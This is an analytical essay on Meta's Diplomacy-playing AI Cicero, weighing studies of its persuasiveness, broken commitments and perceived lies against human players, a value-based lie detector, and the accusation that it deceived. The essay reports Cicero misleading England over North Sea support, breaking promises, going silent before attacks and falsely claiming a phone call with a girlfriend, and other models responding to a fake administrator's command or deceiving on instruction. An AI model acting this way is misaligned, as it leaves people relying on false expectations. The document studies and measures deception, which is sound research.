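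If the researchers had played ten such games and the restriction had made no difference to Cicero's 83% chance of winning, it would still have won six or fewer about 7% of the time. Given its share of the seats, it would also have won about six if it were no better than the people. Ten games might therefore have been too few to tell a complete loss of its advantage from bad luck.

The restriction would also have left Cicero with its most useful messages. A request for support counts as information about a move, so Cicero could still have asked England to help it take Burgundy. If it had kept winning, the games would have shown that it didn't need small talk or reassurance, but they wouldn't have shown that it could win without sending messages.

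## Persuasion: how often players changed their moves at another's suggestion

Wongkamjan and colleagues compared planned orders with final ones in the 24 games of 2024. This is the most direct measurement yet of Cicero's persuasiveness, but it covers only one kind of influence.

### What counts as persuasion

Suppose that one player suggests an order $a$ to another. Let $I$ be the set of orders that the listener planned before talking, and $F$ the set that the listener finally gave. The study counts the suggestion as persuasion if

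$$a \in F \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin I$$

which means that the suggested order appears in the final orders but not in the original plan.

In the exchange about Sweden, Germany's plan $I$ contains "F SKA - NTH", so England's suggestion of "F SKA - SWE" counts as persuasion if $F$ contains that order. If $I$ had already contained it, the suggestion would not count, even if the move succeeded only because England supported it. Whether the move was good for Germany does not affect the count.

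Without the planned orders, persuasion is much harder to identify. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) studies games between people on webDiplomacy, where nobody records plans before talking. In one example, Turkey, which has already betrayed Russia once, proposes a new alliance and suggests that Russia use its armies in Galicia and Ukraine to attack Warsaw or Moscow. Russia then attacks both cities, and Turkey supports the attack on Moscow. Li and colleagues treat this as successful persuasion, and it may well be, but Russia could already have planned to attack both cities.

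The 2024 study handles this problem better for people than for Cicero. People entered their plans before talking, whereas Cicero's logged plans were the ones it based its messages on. Because Cicero replans as it talks, a plan logged late in the turn could already include another player's suggestion. The detector would then miss the persuasion, and Cicero would look harder to persuade than it was.

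### How often attempts succeeded

People and Cicero each tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues report how often these attempts succeeded but not how many there were, so the last two columns of this table are rough estimates from their percentages.

| Sender and listener | Messages | Success rate per attempt | Estimated attempts | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
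| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 182 | 38 |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 557 | 61 |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 412 | 35 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 1,066 | 75 |

Of the 6,960 messages Cicero sent to people, 8% (about 557) were attempts at persuasion, and 10.9% of those (about 61) succeeded. Cicero therefore changed a person's move two or three times per game.

If every attempt were independent, the ten-point gap between people and Cicero would have a standard error of about three points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. The real uncertainty is larger, because a few persuasive players may account for many of the successes.

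Cicero partly made up for its low success rate by writing more. Each human opponent persuaded a given human player to change a move about 0.27 times per game, and each Cicero did so about 0.22 times. These figures are the estimated successes divided by the number of opponents of each kind.

A footnote in the paper probably reverses Cicero and humans when it states that humans attempt persuasion more times per game because Cicero communicates more overall. If both attempt persuasion in 8% of their messages, Cicero's average of about 205 messages per game implies 16 attempts, while a person's average of 107 implies nine.

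Whether persuasion worked depended as much on the listener as on the speaker. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people but in 8.6% of their attempts to persuade Cicero, which is close to the rate at which Ciceros persuaded each other. Jonathan May told Lee that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing" and that it "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". The figures support a milder version of both remarks, since Cicero did persuade people and they sometimes persuaded it. In the league, its support orders also fitted other players' moves better after it had talked to them.

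The detector was fairly accurate, with a precision of 0.81 (81% of the cases it flagged were real) and a recall of 0.72 (it found 72% of the real cases). Multiplying the estimates by 0.81/0.72 corrects for both kinds of error and raises Cicero's successes with people from 61 to about 68, and people's successes with each other from 38 to about 43. This assumes that the detector works equally well on messages from Cicero and from people. The researchers checked it on about 4,800 messages, which would contain only about 40 cases of successful persuasion, so the precision and recall could each be off by ten points or more.

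### Moves that players might have made anyway

A player can change plans during a ten-minute turn for many reasons. Germany might notice that nobody is defending Sweden, or hear from France that Russia is about to leave it. If England also suggests moving to Sweden, the detector attributes the change to England.

To correct for this, the researchers would need to know how often listeners switch to a move that another player wants without being asked. If $b$ is that share and $p$ is the share of the remaining cases in which the suggestion changes the listener's mind, the measured success rate is

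$$s = b + (1-b)\,p$$

Nobody has measured $b$ for these games. The table shows what $p$ would be for three assumed values.

| Assumed share who would have switched anyway | People persuading people | Cicero persuading people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 16.9% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 12.3% | 1.0% |

If one listener in ten would have changed moves anyway, Cicero persuaded almost nobody, while people still persuaded each other about one time in eight. Correcting for this leaves people more persuasive than Cicero in every row, but it greatly changes Cicero's apparent influence.

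The share may also differ between the two. Cicero suggests only orders that it predicts the listener is reasonably likely to give, so its listeners may often have reached the same move without help. But this could also make Cicero look less persuasive than it was, because some of its suggestions must have matched what the listener already planned. Those suggestions could never count as successes, so if the researchers counted them as attempts, they would lower Cicero's success rate. A person who suggested more surprising moves would have had fewer such attempts.

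A later method from the same team comes closer to the missing comparison. For their 2025 lie detector, Wongkamjan and colleagues used Cicero's value function to estimate how attractive a proposal would look to the player who received it:

$$U = u(\hat a, \hat b) - u(a, \hat b)$$

Here $u$ is the listener's expected score, $\hat a$ is the move the other player suggests, $a$ is the listener's own likely plan, and $\hat b$ is what the other player promises to do. A positive $U$ means the listener would gain by following the suggestion, provided the promise is honest.

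Suppose, with invented numbers, that Germany can expect to score 0.16 by moving to Sweden with English support and 0.13 by moving to the North Sea, so $U$ is 0.03. Researchers could recalculate the score for Sweden without the support. If it dropped to 0.11, England's offer would have made Sweden the better choice. If it were still 0.15, Germany had a good reason to go there whatever England wrote. This would help separate the two cases, although a value function cannot show what a particular person would have done. Researchers could test this more reliably by withholding some suggestions at random and counting how often the intended recipients made those moves anyway.

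### Influence that leaves no suggested move

The detector looks for a specific order, but much of what Diplomacy players want from each other is more general. In one of the 2024 games, a Cicero playing Turkey told Italy that an alliance between them was the strongest in the game and asked whether Italy would like to work together. A message like this could shape both players' moves for game years to come, but the detector can't pick it up because it suggests no specific order.

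The measure also misses most cases where one player persuades another not to attack. In another game, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. If a player in France's position had planned to enter Burgundy and then dropped the plan, the final orders would lack the attack but would not contain any move Germany had suggested. This is a serious gap, because a player with several neighbors cannot defend every border and depends on some of them to stay away. A player can also persuade an ally to stick to a plan that someone else is trying to change. The detector misses this too, because the planned and final orders are the same.

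Cicero's apologies for missing an ally's message were influence of this kind. According to Markus Zijlstra in Dharna and colleagues, Cicero had sometimes gone silent after the ally rejected its plan in favor of one that suited Cicero less. Counting moves would record only a failed suggestion and an apology that asked for nothing, even though the apology may have saved the alliance.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also say that their rates are low because both people and Cicero discuss a plan back and forth before anyone changes a move, and the detector cannot follow such long conversations. It probably misses more persuasion by people than by Cicero. The researchers describe Cicero's messages as more transactional than those of top players, who concentrate on building alliances. But Zijlstra's examples are a reason to think the detector may have missed some of Cicero's persuasion too.

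### Listeners who knew about the bot

The success rates also depend on who players thought they were talking to. Players may ignore a sensible suggestion if they think it comes from a bot, even if they would have accepted it from a person. The 10.9% figure therefore reflects both the quality of Cicero's suggestions and players' distrust of bots.

Distrust of bots could also have raised the rate at which people persuaded each other. With only one to three other humans in a game, a player who recognized another human might have been especially keen to cooperate. If so, people would have persuaded each other less often in an ordinary game with seven human players, and the gap between 21.1% and 10.9% would overstate how much better people are at persuasion.

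Players in the study guessed throughout the game which opponents were bots, so the researchers could compare Cicero's success at persuading people who took it for human and people who did not. The paper reports only the overall rate. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where it passed as human, but nobody can calculate the same success rate for those games without the players' planned orders.

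### Whether talk pays in games between people

Cicero won despite a lower success rate at persuasion, so persuasion may not matter much in Diplomacy. Games between people are a better test of this, because no player in them has Cicero's planning engine.

Li and colleagues analyzed 4,000 such games from webDiplomacy, choosing games that each included several experienced players. They used a language model to label each message with whichever of eight negotiation tactics it contained. On a test set of 128 messages, the model agreed moderately well with three expert annotators, and better than paid crowd workers did. The researchers then compared how much a player used each tactic with how many supply centers the player gained or lost that year.

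All eight tactics were associated with gains. The second column of this table gives the correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The third column gives the result of a regression that also accounts for how much the player wrote.

| Tactic | Correlation with gains | Coefficient after allowing for message volume |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
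| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologizing | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Paying compliments | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Even the strongest correlation, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Volume also complicates all of them, because a player who writes more will use more of every tactic. Once the researchers allowed for volume, only discussing moves and building rapport still had a clearly positive relationship with gains. Four tactics had a negative one, and apologies and compliments had almost none. (Li and colleagues give the coefficient for rapport as 0.51 in their text and 0.41 in their table, but it is clearly positive either way.)

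The negative coefficients are weak evidence that players should avoid those tactics. The tactics overlap so much that a regression cannot reliably separate their effects, and players may offer more reassurance or reasons when a position is already going badly. The positive result for discussing moves has a similar weakness, because a player with many units has more moves to discuss and more ways to gain centers.

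Li and colleagues controlled for position by comparing eventual winners with randomly chosen losers when both held the same number of centers. With five centers, winners used about 20 tactics per year and losers about 12.5; with six, about 18 and 11. The difference was statistically clear from four to eight centers, so being ahead does not fully explain why winners talked more. Winners may still have been better players in general, who both wrote more and chose better moves.

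These results fit the idea that talking helps people win, especially when they discuss concrete plans and build a relationship, but they do not show that talking causes the gains. They also do not measure persuasion directly, because a label such as "rapport" records what the sender was trying to do, whether or not the other player changed a move.

### Newer language models as persuaders

*Democratizing Diplomacy* measured whether a conversation improved one player's attitude toward another, which is closer to what the 2024 detector misses. In its test with Turkey, an attempt at persuasion counted as a success if another power stopped describing Turkey as an enemy. Three language models took turns playing Turkey, with 20 trials for each method of persuasion.

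Lies succeeded 11% of the time overall, and the fake administrator's command 31%. The published version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports confidence intervals that include zero for appeals to reason, empathy and fairness. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the three persuaders, hardly changed anyone's attitude without the fake command. The low success rates are not surprising, because Turkey had only one turn to overcome the hostility of every other power.

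A player whose attitude improves may still not make a better move. In other games from the same study, four models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, as judged by a language model. Some of these failures may have been mistakes, since general-purpose models often wrote support orders that the rules did not allow.

Talk made a clearer difference in a simpler game. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had four players compete for 12 territories under rules adapted from the board game Risk. Each player had a secret goal and could negotiate in private, and no agreement was binding. The researchers changed how one language model negotiated and compared its results with those of an unchanged model over 162 starting positions:

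| Change to the model's negotiation | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation at all | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one partner | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when useful | 32.7% |

The result for a single partner could be due to chance, but the other changes had statistically significant effects. The way a model negotiated could therefore matter a great deal, at least against other language models. The researchers designed the game to be easier to plan than Diplomacy, so the size of the effect does not apply to Diplomacy. They also write that planning matters more than coordination in Diplomacy, but they cite the 2024 study of Cicero for this, so it is not independent evidence.

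When the language models played with people, people won 41.5% of their games and the models won 22.0% from the same starting positions. People promised help much less often, offering support 0.06 times per deal compared with 0.38 for the models. Refusing other players' requests may be as useful as getting them to accept one's own. Cicero was hard to persuade, which may have helped it even though it was not very persuasive itself.

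### How much persuasion could have added to Cicero's lead

The estimated counts put a rough upper limit on how much the measured persuasion was worth in the 2024 games. Cicero finished with an average of 6.0 supply centers, 2.7 more than the human average of 3.3. Counting both Cicero and human listeners, each Cicero persuaded someone about 1.4 times per game on average, and each person did so about 1.1 times.

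If every successful suggestion gained the persuader a whole center, persuasion would explain only 0.3 centers of Cicero's lead. That assumption is generous, because many suggested moves do not capture anything. People changed a move at another player's suggestion about 1.4 times per game, and Ciceros about 1.1 times. If they also lost a center each time, persuasion would explain 0.6 centers, still less than a quarter of the lead.

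A center captured early can add more than one center to the final count, because it provides a unit for later attacks. The counts of persuasion also leave out truces and alliances. But these effects could explain most of Cicero's lead only if it was much better than people at the kinds of persuasion that the detector cannot find. The survey suggests it was not, as more than half of the players who answered said they could not make plans with the AIs, so better moves remain the more likely explanation.

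This limit applies to the persuasion Cicero achieved, and a more persuasive player with the same planning engine might have gained more. If Cicero had matched people's success rate of 21.1%, its 557 attempts to persuade people would have produced about 118 successes instead of 61, or roughly 0.6 more per Cicero per game. At half a center each, those would have added about 0.3 centers to its average of 6.0. Lasting alliances could have added more, but Cicero had little means of pursuing them because it chose its requests one turn at a time.

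## Broken promises and lies: Cicero compared with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same 24 games to compare how honest Cicero and people were. By their count, people broke commitments about twice as often per message as Cicero did. Yet people were about twice as likely, per message, to suspect Cicero of lying as to suspect each other. Neither figure is very reliable, because about half of the broken commitments that the researchers' program flagged were errors, and people were poor at recognizing lies.

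### Three measures of dishonesty

The researchers measured three things narrower than deception, because measuring deception directly would have required knowing what each listener believed before and after a message.

A *broken commitment* occurs when a player says it will make a move and its final orders do not contain that move. If $a$ is the promised order and $F$ is the set of the player's final orders, then

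$$\mathrm{BC}(a, F) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \notin F \\ 0 & \text{if } a \in F \end{cases}$$

Agreeing to another player's suggestion counts as a promise. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but attacks England in Norway instead, that counts as one broken promise. A program finds these cases using the same AMR translations it uses to find persuasion.

A *self-labelled lie* is a message its human sender marked as a lie when sending it, and a *perceived lie* is one its human receiver marked as a lie. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues introduced both measures in their 2020 paper *It Takes Two to Lie*. They had people label the messages they sent and received in twelve games, which later supplied the training examples for the AMR program. They told players that lying typically means saying something you know to be false in order to deceive the listener. Players in the 2024 study also marked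 hedging about alliances and anything else that felt deceptive to them.

The three measures can disagree about the same promise. Suppose that Germany tells England it will move to Sweden, and that both players label their messages accurately:

| What happens | Broken commitment | Self-labelled lie | Perceived lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany always meant to attack Norway, and England trusts it | Yes | Yes | No |
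| Germany means it, but later moves to Denmark to defend against France | Yes | No | No |
| Germany goes to Sweden, but England doesn't believe the promise | No | No | Yes |
| Germany goes to Sweden, but lies in the same message about Russia's plans | No | Yes | No |

Wongkamjan and colleagues give the Denmark case as an example of deception, even if Germany didn't intend to deceive, because England is left with a false belief and may waste an order supporting Germany. Most people would call it a change of plan, unless Germany deliberately kept quiet about it.

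Cicero did not label whether its own messages were lies, so the study can compare it with people only on broken commitments and perceived lies. Neither measure shows whether Cicero was planning to do what it said.

### How often each side broke its word

| Sender and listener | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
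| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |

Per message, Cicero broke commitments to people half as often as people broke them to each other. If messages were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The uncertainty is greater than that, because one or two unreliable players could account for many of the 35 cases between people. The difference between 1.5% and 1.2% could easily be chance, so there is no sign that people kept their word to bots any better or worse than to each other.

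Cicero's messages were more reliable on average than people's, but it broke almost as many commitments per game because it wrote almost twice as much. Each Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game, and each person about 1.4. On average, each human opponent broke about 0.25 commitments to a given player per game, and each Cicero about 0.2.

### Errors in the count

To check the program, the researchers had experts judge 4,792 messages from both people and Cicero:

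| | Program flagged a broken commitment | Program flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts saw a lie | 20 | 8 |
| Experts saw no lie | 19 | 4,745 |

The program's precision was therefore 20/39, or 0.51, and its recall was 20/28, or 0.71. With so few cases, either figure could be off by about 0.15.

If the program made the same proportion of errors for Cicero as for people, the rates in the earlier table would be wrong but the ratio between them would still be right. The researchers do not report its accuracy separately for Cicero and for people. If two thirds of the flags on Cicero's messages were correct, but only one third of those on people's messages, overall precision would still be about 0.51, and Cicero would have broken its commitments to people as often as people broke theirs to each other. The program could be less accurate for people because it tends to invent moves when it translates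 short replies such as "Sure", and people in a hurry may write more of them.

The program's errors could also make the gap look smaller than it is. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the messages in which experts saw no lie. If that rate was the same for Cicero and for people, correcting for it and for the lies the program missed would put lies at about 0.5% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.6% of messages between people.

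Even a correctly flagged broken commitment can be harmless. The formula checks commitments only against final orders, so it counts Germany as breaking its commitment even if Germany writes a minute later to say that it is going to Denmark after all. This matters especially for Cicero, which makes a new plan after every message. MetaAI_Official said that Cicero doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

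People also broke promises they had apparently made in good faith. One person playing France agreed to Germany's request to keep Burgundy clear, marked the reply as true and then moved into Burgundy. In another game, a person playing England wrote "Yeah I am holding London" and marked it as true, but then moved the army in London to Edinburgh. These players may have changed their minds or chosen the wrong label.

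The program also misses a lot of dishonesty, because it checks only specific moves. When Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to Italy, the person playing Italy replied "Of course!" The researchers call this a deception that their program could not detect. In another game, France and Germany agreed during a long conversation to keep their units away from their shared border. Germany then moved into the Ruhr, but the program missed the broken agreement because it looks back only one message.

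Wongkamjan and colleagues say that people often lie about relationships, so the program may undercount people's dishonesty more than Cicero's. But Cicero's talk of friendship could mislead people too, because it proposes lasting alliances while planning only for the current turn. Dharna and colleagues report that Markus Zijlstra noticed Cicero going silent before hostile moves. The program cannot count these silences either, because there is no message to check.

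### Promises are a better denominator than messages

A player can break few promises per message either by keeping its promises or by making few of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people promised a specific move in 6% of their messages to each other and Cicero did so in 3% of its messages to people. Both would then have broken about a quarter of their promises, and Cicero would have broken fewer per message only because it made fewer. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report how many promises each side made, so nobody can use their published figures to calculate what share of its promises each side broke.

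*Democratizing Diplomacy* measures how often general-purpose language models break their promises. Each tested model played France in eight games. One language model picked out the tested model's promises and sorted them into four types, and a second checked whether its next orders kept them. The tested models most often broke promises to support another player or join an attack. Almost half of the promises made by one model, Qwen3, were of neutrality, which a player can keep by doing nothing. A player who mostly promises peace may therefore look more reliable than one who promises help. To compare Cicero's honesty with people's, researchers would need to know what kinds of promises each made as well as how many.

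### Lies that people admitted to

People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, and sent 273 of those to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide the number of lies sent to each kind of recipient by all 7,395 messages that people sent. The last column of this table is a separate calculation, which divides the same number by the messages people sent to that kind of recipient.

| Recipient | Self-labelled lies | Published share of all human messages | Share of messages to that recipient (own calculation) |
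|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 273 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| People | 45 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Per message, people were 2.7 times as likely to lie to Cicero as to each other, which is a large difference. The published figures make them look six times as likely, in large part because people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages.

In Peskov and colleagues' all-human games, people marked 4.9% of their messages as lies. People in the 2024 games therefore lied to Cicero about as often as people in the earlier games lied to each other, and were unusually honest with other humans. They may have seen the few other humans in a game as natural allies. They may also have left some lies unmarked, since they had only ten minutes per turn.

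Wongkamjan and colleagues think that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it didn't hold grudges. Lee reports that people lied to Cicero more once they recognized it as an AI, but the paper gives only totals for each kind of recipient. The researchers could test the claim by comparing each player's lies to a given opponent before and after the player guessed that the opponent was a bot.

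Although people admitted to more lies when writing to Cicero, they did not break more detected commitments to it. Many of the lies probably concerned something other than the sender's next move. In their 2025 paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues used keywords to sort the 842 lies in Peskov and colleagues' games. Only 286, about a third, contained a word such as "attack" or "support". A few dozen each matched keywords for feigned trust, false excuses and withheld information, and more than half matched none. Keywords are a crude test, since any lie containing "sorry" could count as a false excuse. Still, the result suggests that checking promised moves would miss most of the lies people tell.

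The 2024 researchers also asked experts to judge 1,611 messages that people had sent in four of the games. The senders had marked 75 of these as lies, but the experts agreed on only three. The experts also saw lies in 13 messages that the senders had not marked. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people's labels are not always correct. However, senders know whether they meant what they wrote, while experts have to infer it from the messages and moves, and an insincere offer of friendship may leave no evidence. The disagreement is therefore also a reason to doubt the experts' judgments, which the researchers used to measure their program's accuracy.

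### Why people suspected Cicero more

People marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies (1,005 of 6,960), compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people (162 of 2,276). In a typical game, a person suspected each Cicero of lying almost four times and each human opponent about once.

Most of these suspicions were probably wrong. Receivers suspected 162 messages between people, but the senders had marked only five of them as lies. A random selection of 162 messages would have included about three lies. In Peskov and colleagues' study, about 25% of players' suspicions were correct, compared with 3% here.

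Cicero's messages have no sender labels to compare, but experts judged 1,868 messages that people had received from Cicero and from other people. The receivers had suspected that 289 of these were lies. The experts saw only 12 lies, five of which the receivers had suspected. Perceived lies are therefore better evidence of distrust than of dishonesty.

The way players labelled messages may partly explain their distrust of Cicero. They could mark messages they sent as neutral, but not messages they received, so they had no suitable label for a muddled or irrelevant message from Cicero. Cicero also sometimes contradicted itself, and a player might reasonably have marked one of two conflicting messages as a lie even if Cicero had only made a mistake.

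Jonathan May's comments to Lee fit this explanation. May said that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". If that were true of its specific promises, the program should have found many more broken ones. His remark fits the figures better if the mismatch was mainly in vague or friendly messages, which the program does not check.

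People may also have trusted a message less because they thought a bot had written it. The study does not report whether they became more suspicious of an opponent after identifying it as a bot. That comparison could help show how much of the distrust came from what Cicero wrote and how much from distrust of bots.

Some of the suspicion may have been justified. If Cicero wrote warmly to a neighbor and then attacked, the neighbor had good reason to doubt its next message. The program would count a broken commitment only if Cicero had also promised a specific move. So people may have noticed a real pattern that the count of broken commitments misses, even if they were poor at spotting individual lies.

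### A lie detector that considers what players could gain

In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to detect lies by looking for offers that are too good to be true. Their program, CTRL-D, uses Cicero's value function to estimate what each player could gain or lose from a proposal.

In the paper's example, Austria and Italy are allies. Austria says that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks Italy to support the Austrian army there. Italy could attack Vienna instead. Austria says that its army will stay in Serbia, but really plans to attack Trieste. The program calculates three numbers:

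- **Bait** is how much better off Italy would be if it helped instead of attacking Vienna, assuming that Austria keeps its word.
- **Switch** is how much Italy would lose, after agreeing to help, if Austria attacked Trieste instead of keeping its word.
- **Edge** is how much better off Austria would be if Italy helped instead of attacking Vienna, assuming that Austria attacks Trieste.

Bait is the same quantity as $U$ in the example of Germany's move to Sweden. The formulas for switch and edge use the same symbols, plus $b$ for what the sender might do instead of keeping its promise and $v$ for the sender's expected score:

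$$\begin{aligned}
\text{switch} &= u(\hat a, \hat b) - u(\hat a, b) \\
\text{edge} &= v(\hat a, b) - v(a, b)
\end{aligned}$$

Austria's proposal looks attractive to Italy (bait 0.054), but Italy would lose almost twice as much from a betrayal (switch 0.102) as it seems to gain by helping. Austria would gain slightly from the deception (edge 0.011).

A neural network combines the three numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording and estimates the probability that the message is a lie. The researchers trained it on messages from Peskov and colleagues' games, using the senders' own labels, and tested it on 1,000 others, of which 80 were lies. For comparison, they tried two ways of using Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model from Meta, and included results from an earlier program by Peskov and colleagues and from the players in those games.

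| Lie detector | Share of its flags that were lies | Share of lies it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% |
| CTRL-D, only on messages that propose moves | 87% | 41% |
| Peskov and colleagues' program | 26% | 17% |
| Human players | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1, judging whether a message is deceptive | 10% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, comparing promised orders with those Cicero predicts | 15% | 7% |

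CTRL-D caught slightly more lies than people did, with far fewer false alarms. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. In the remaining message, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden. Germany kept its promise even though it could have gained by betraying Russia.

With only 20 flags, CTRL-D's true precision could be as low as 75%. Llama 3.1 found more lies when it judged messages directly, but it flagged 45.5% of all messages. Flagging that many at random would have caught about 45% of the lies, and 8% of the flags would have been correct.

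The researchers then tried CTRL-D on a much larger collection of webDiplomacy games, which have no lie labels. It flagged 1.4% of the messages they sampled. Human reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders and agreed with 73% of the flags. This test has the same weakness as the 2024 count, because it would treat an honest change of plans as a lie.

CTRL-D improves on the 2024 program in two ways. It was trained on messages that their senders marked as lies, so it comes closer to measuring intent than a program that only compares promises with orders. It also doesn't need the sender's final orders, so it could warn a player before the turn ends, although the researchers haven't tested this in live games. Its precision of 95% is not directly comparable with the earlier program's 51%, because the first was measured against senders' labels and the second against experts'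 judgments.

The 2025 paper does not give separate results for Cicero's messages, so it does not show whether Cicero was more honest than people. CTRL-D also learned only from human lies, and a high score for bait or switch would not prove that Cicero had planned a betrayal.

Cicero's own records could provide a more direct test. The 2024 researchers logged the intents behind its messages but counted broken commitments using only its final orders. Comparing each promise with the intent behind it could show which promises contradicted Cicero's plan when it made them and which it broke because it later changed its plan.

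## What the findings imply for the claim that Cicero deceived

The best-known accusation against Cicero is based on a few conversations from 2022 rather than on how often it broke promises. In *AI Deception*, Peter Park and four colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar", although Meta had tried to make it honest. They repeated the charge for general readers in The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, calling Cicero a "master of deception".

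Their definition of deception is much broader than lying. It covers systematically causing others to believe false things in order to achieve something other than the truth, such as winning a game. A system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals, if it regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

### The promise about the North Sea

The main example cited for the claim that Cicero deceived comes from a game in which it played France. Cicero and Germany agreed to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone attacked. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and remarked, "England thinks I'm supporting him". Cicero finished the game with more than twice as many centers as the runner-up.

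Park and colleagues call Cicero's promise to England premeditated deception. Cicero made the promise only after agreeing with Germany to attack, so in their view it cannot have been sincere at first and changed its mind later.

The order of the messages doesn't quite prove this. Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it could have switched to England's side and back within one turn.

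| What Cicero wrote | If it was tricking England throughout | If every message matched its plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea | The plot begins | It plans to help Germany |
| Promised to support England there | A lie to stop England from preparing | It now plans to help England |
| Told Germany to go ahead, adding that England expected support | A report that the trick has worked | It plans to help Germany again |

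Even the last remark fits the right-hand column. Cicero's language model receives its conversations with all six players, so it could correctly describe what England expected after the plan had changed. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers this reading and rejects it as hair-splitting, because England is misled either way.

The language model could also have produced the false promise by itself. It learned from people who sometimes double-cross each other, and it had the conversation with Germany as input, so it may have written to England what a human conspirator would write, regardless of the planning engine's orders. Cicero has a filter to block messages that contradict its plan, but it misses some. Bakhtin and colleagues tested the filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted the plan. It blocked 13 of the 20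 and about a quarter of the other 993. About 0.9% of the messages that passed would therefore contradict the plan, or roughly one per game at the rate Cicero wrote in the league.

The transcript can't show which of these explanations is right. The intents behind the three messages could.

### Meta's defense

Cicero's developers did not claim that it kept every promise. Bakhtin and colleagues called its dialogue "largely honest and helpful" but acknowledged that Cicero occasionally contradicted its own plans. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, tweeted that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched what it currently planned to do, but added that "sometimes it changes its mind". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay written the month after Meta's announcement, quotes both parts. Park and colleagues quote only the words about backstabbing,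 which makes the claim sound stronger than it was.

Andrew Goff, the expert player on the team, gave the same defense when answering questions on Reddit with MetaAI_Official, saying that Cicero "lied" only by accident. He said the team could see that Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them and that it changed the plan later. All these statements date from 2022, before the accusation appeared, so none of them addresses the North Sea promise.

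The developers had a competitive reason to make Cicero honest. Early versions that were more openly deceptive did quite poorly, according to Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. Adam Lerer, one of the developers, said in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that the team "abandoned" deception because Cicero was bad at judging how much a particular lie would hurt later cooperation.

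The defense is incomplete because it covers only the moment when Cicero sends a message. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares two people who agree to share an apartment with someone and then get a dream job in another town. One tells the future housemate immediately, and the other says nothing for weeks. Both have honestly changed their minds, but the second lets the housemate keep relying on the old plan.

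Cicero often behaved like the second person, and its design made this likely. Nothing in the published design prompts it to tell an ally that a promise no longer holds, and the score filter would probably remove a warning that let the ally prepare for an attack.

### Four claims in one accusation

People who say that Cicero deceived may mean any of four things:

1. Cicero sometimes misled people.
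2. It misled them more than human players do.
3. It was good at misleading them.
4. It won because it misled them.

The transcripts are good evidence that Cicero sometimes misled people. Even on Meta's account, England was expecting help that Cicero no longer planned to give. In the 2024 study, which many readers took as clearing Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues also flagged 53 messages in which Cicero appeared to break a commitment to a person. If about half of those flags were errors, as in their accuracy check, around 27 real cases remain, or slightly more than one per game. These cases matter even if the rate is low, because each one could have left someone with a false expectation.

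The other examples in *AI Deception* are weaker evidence of deception than the North Sea promise. In one, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray it. Cicero broke the agreement, but may have been sincere when making it. Park and colleagues count a commitment as honest only if the player keeps it. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that this standard would make even a change of plan announced in advance dishonest.

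In the other example, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. That was false, and it may have helped Cicero pass as human. But the reply looks more like imitation than part of a plan to win. Players in the training games often chatted about their personal lives, and the developers knew that their language model tended to invent similar details about itself as a result. They blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce this, but the filter evidently missed this reply.

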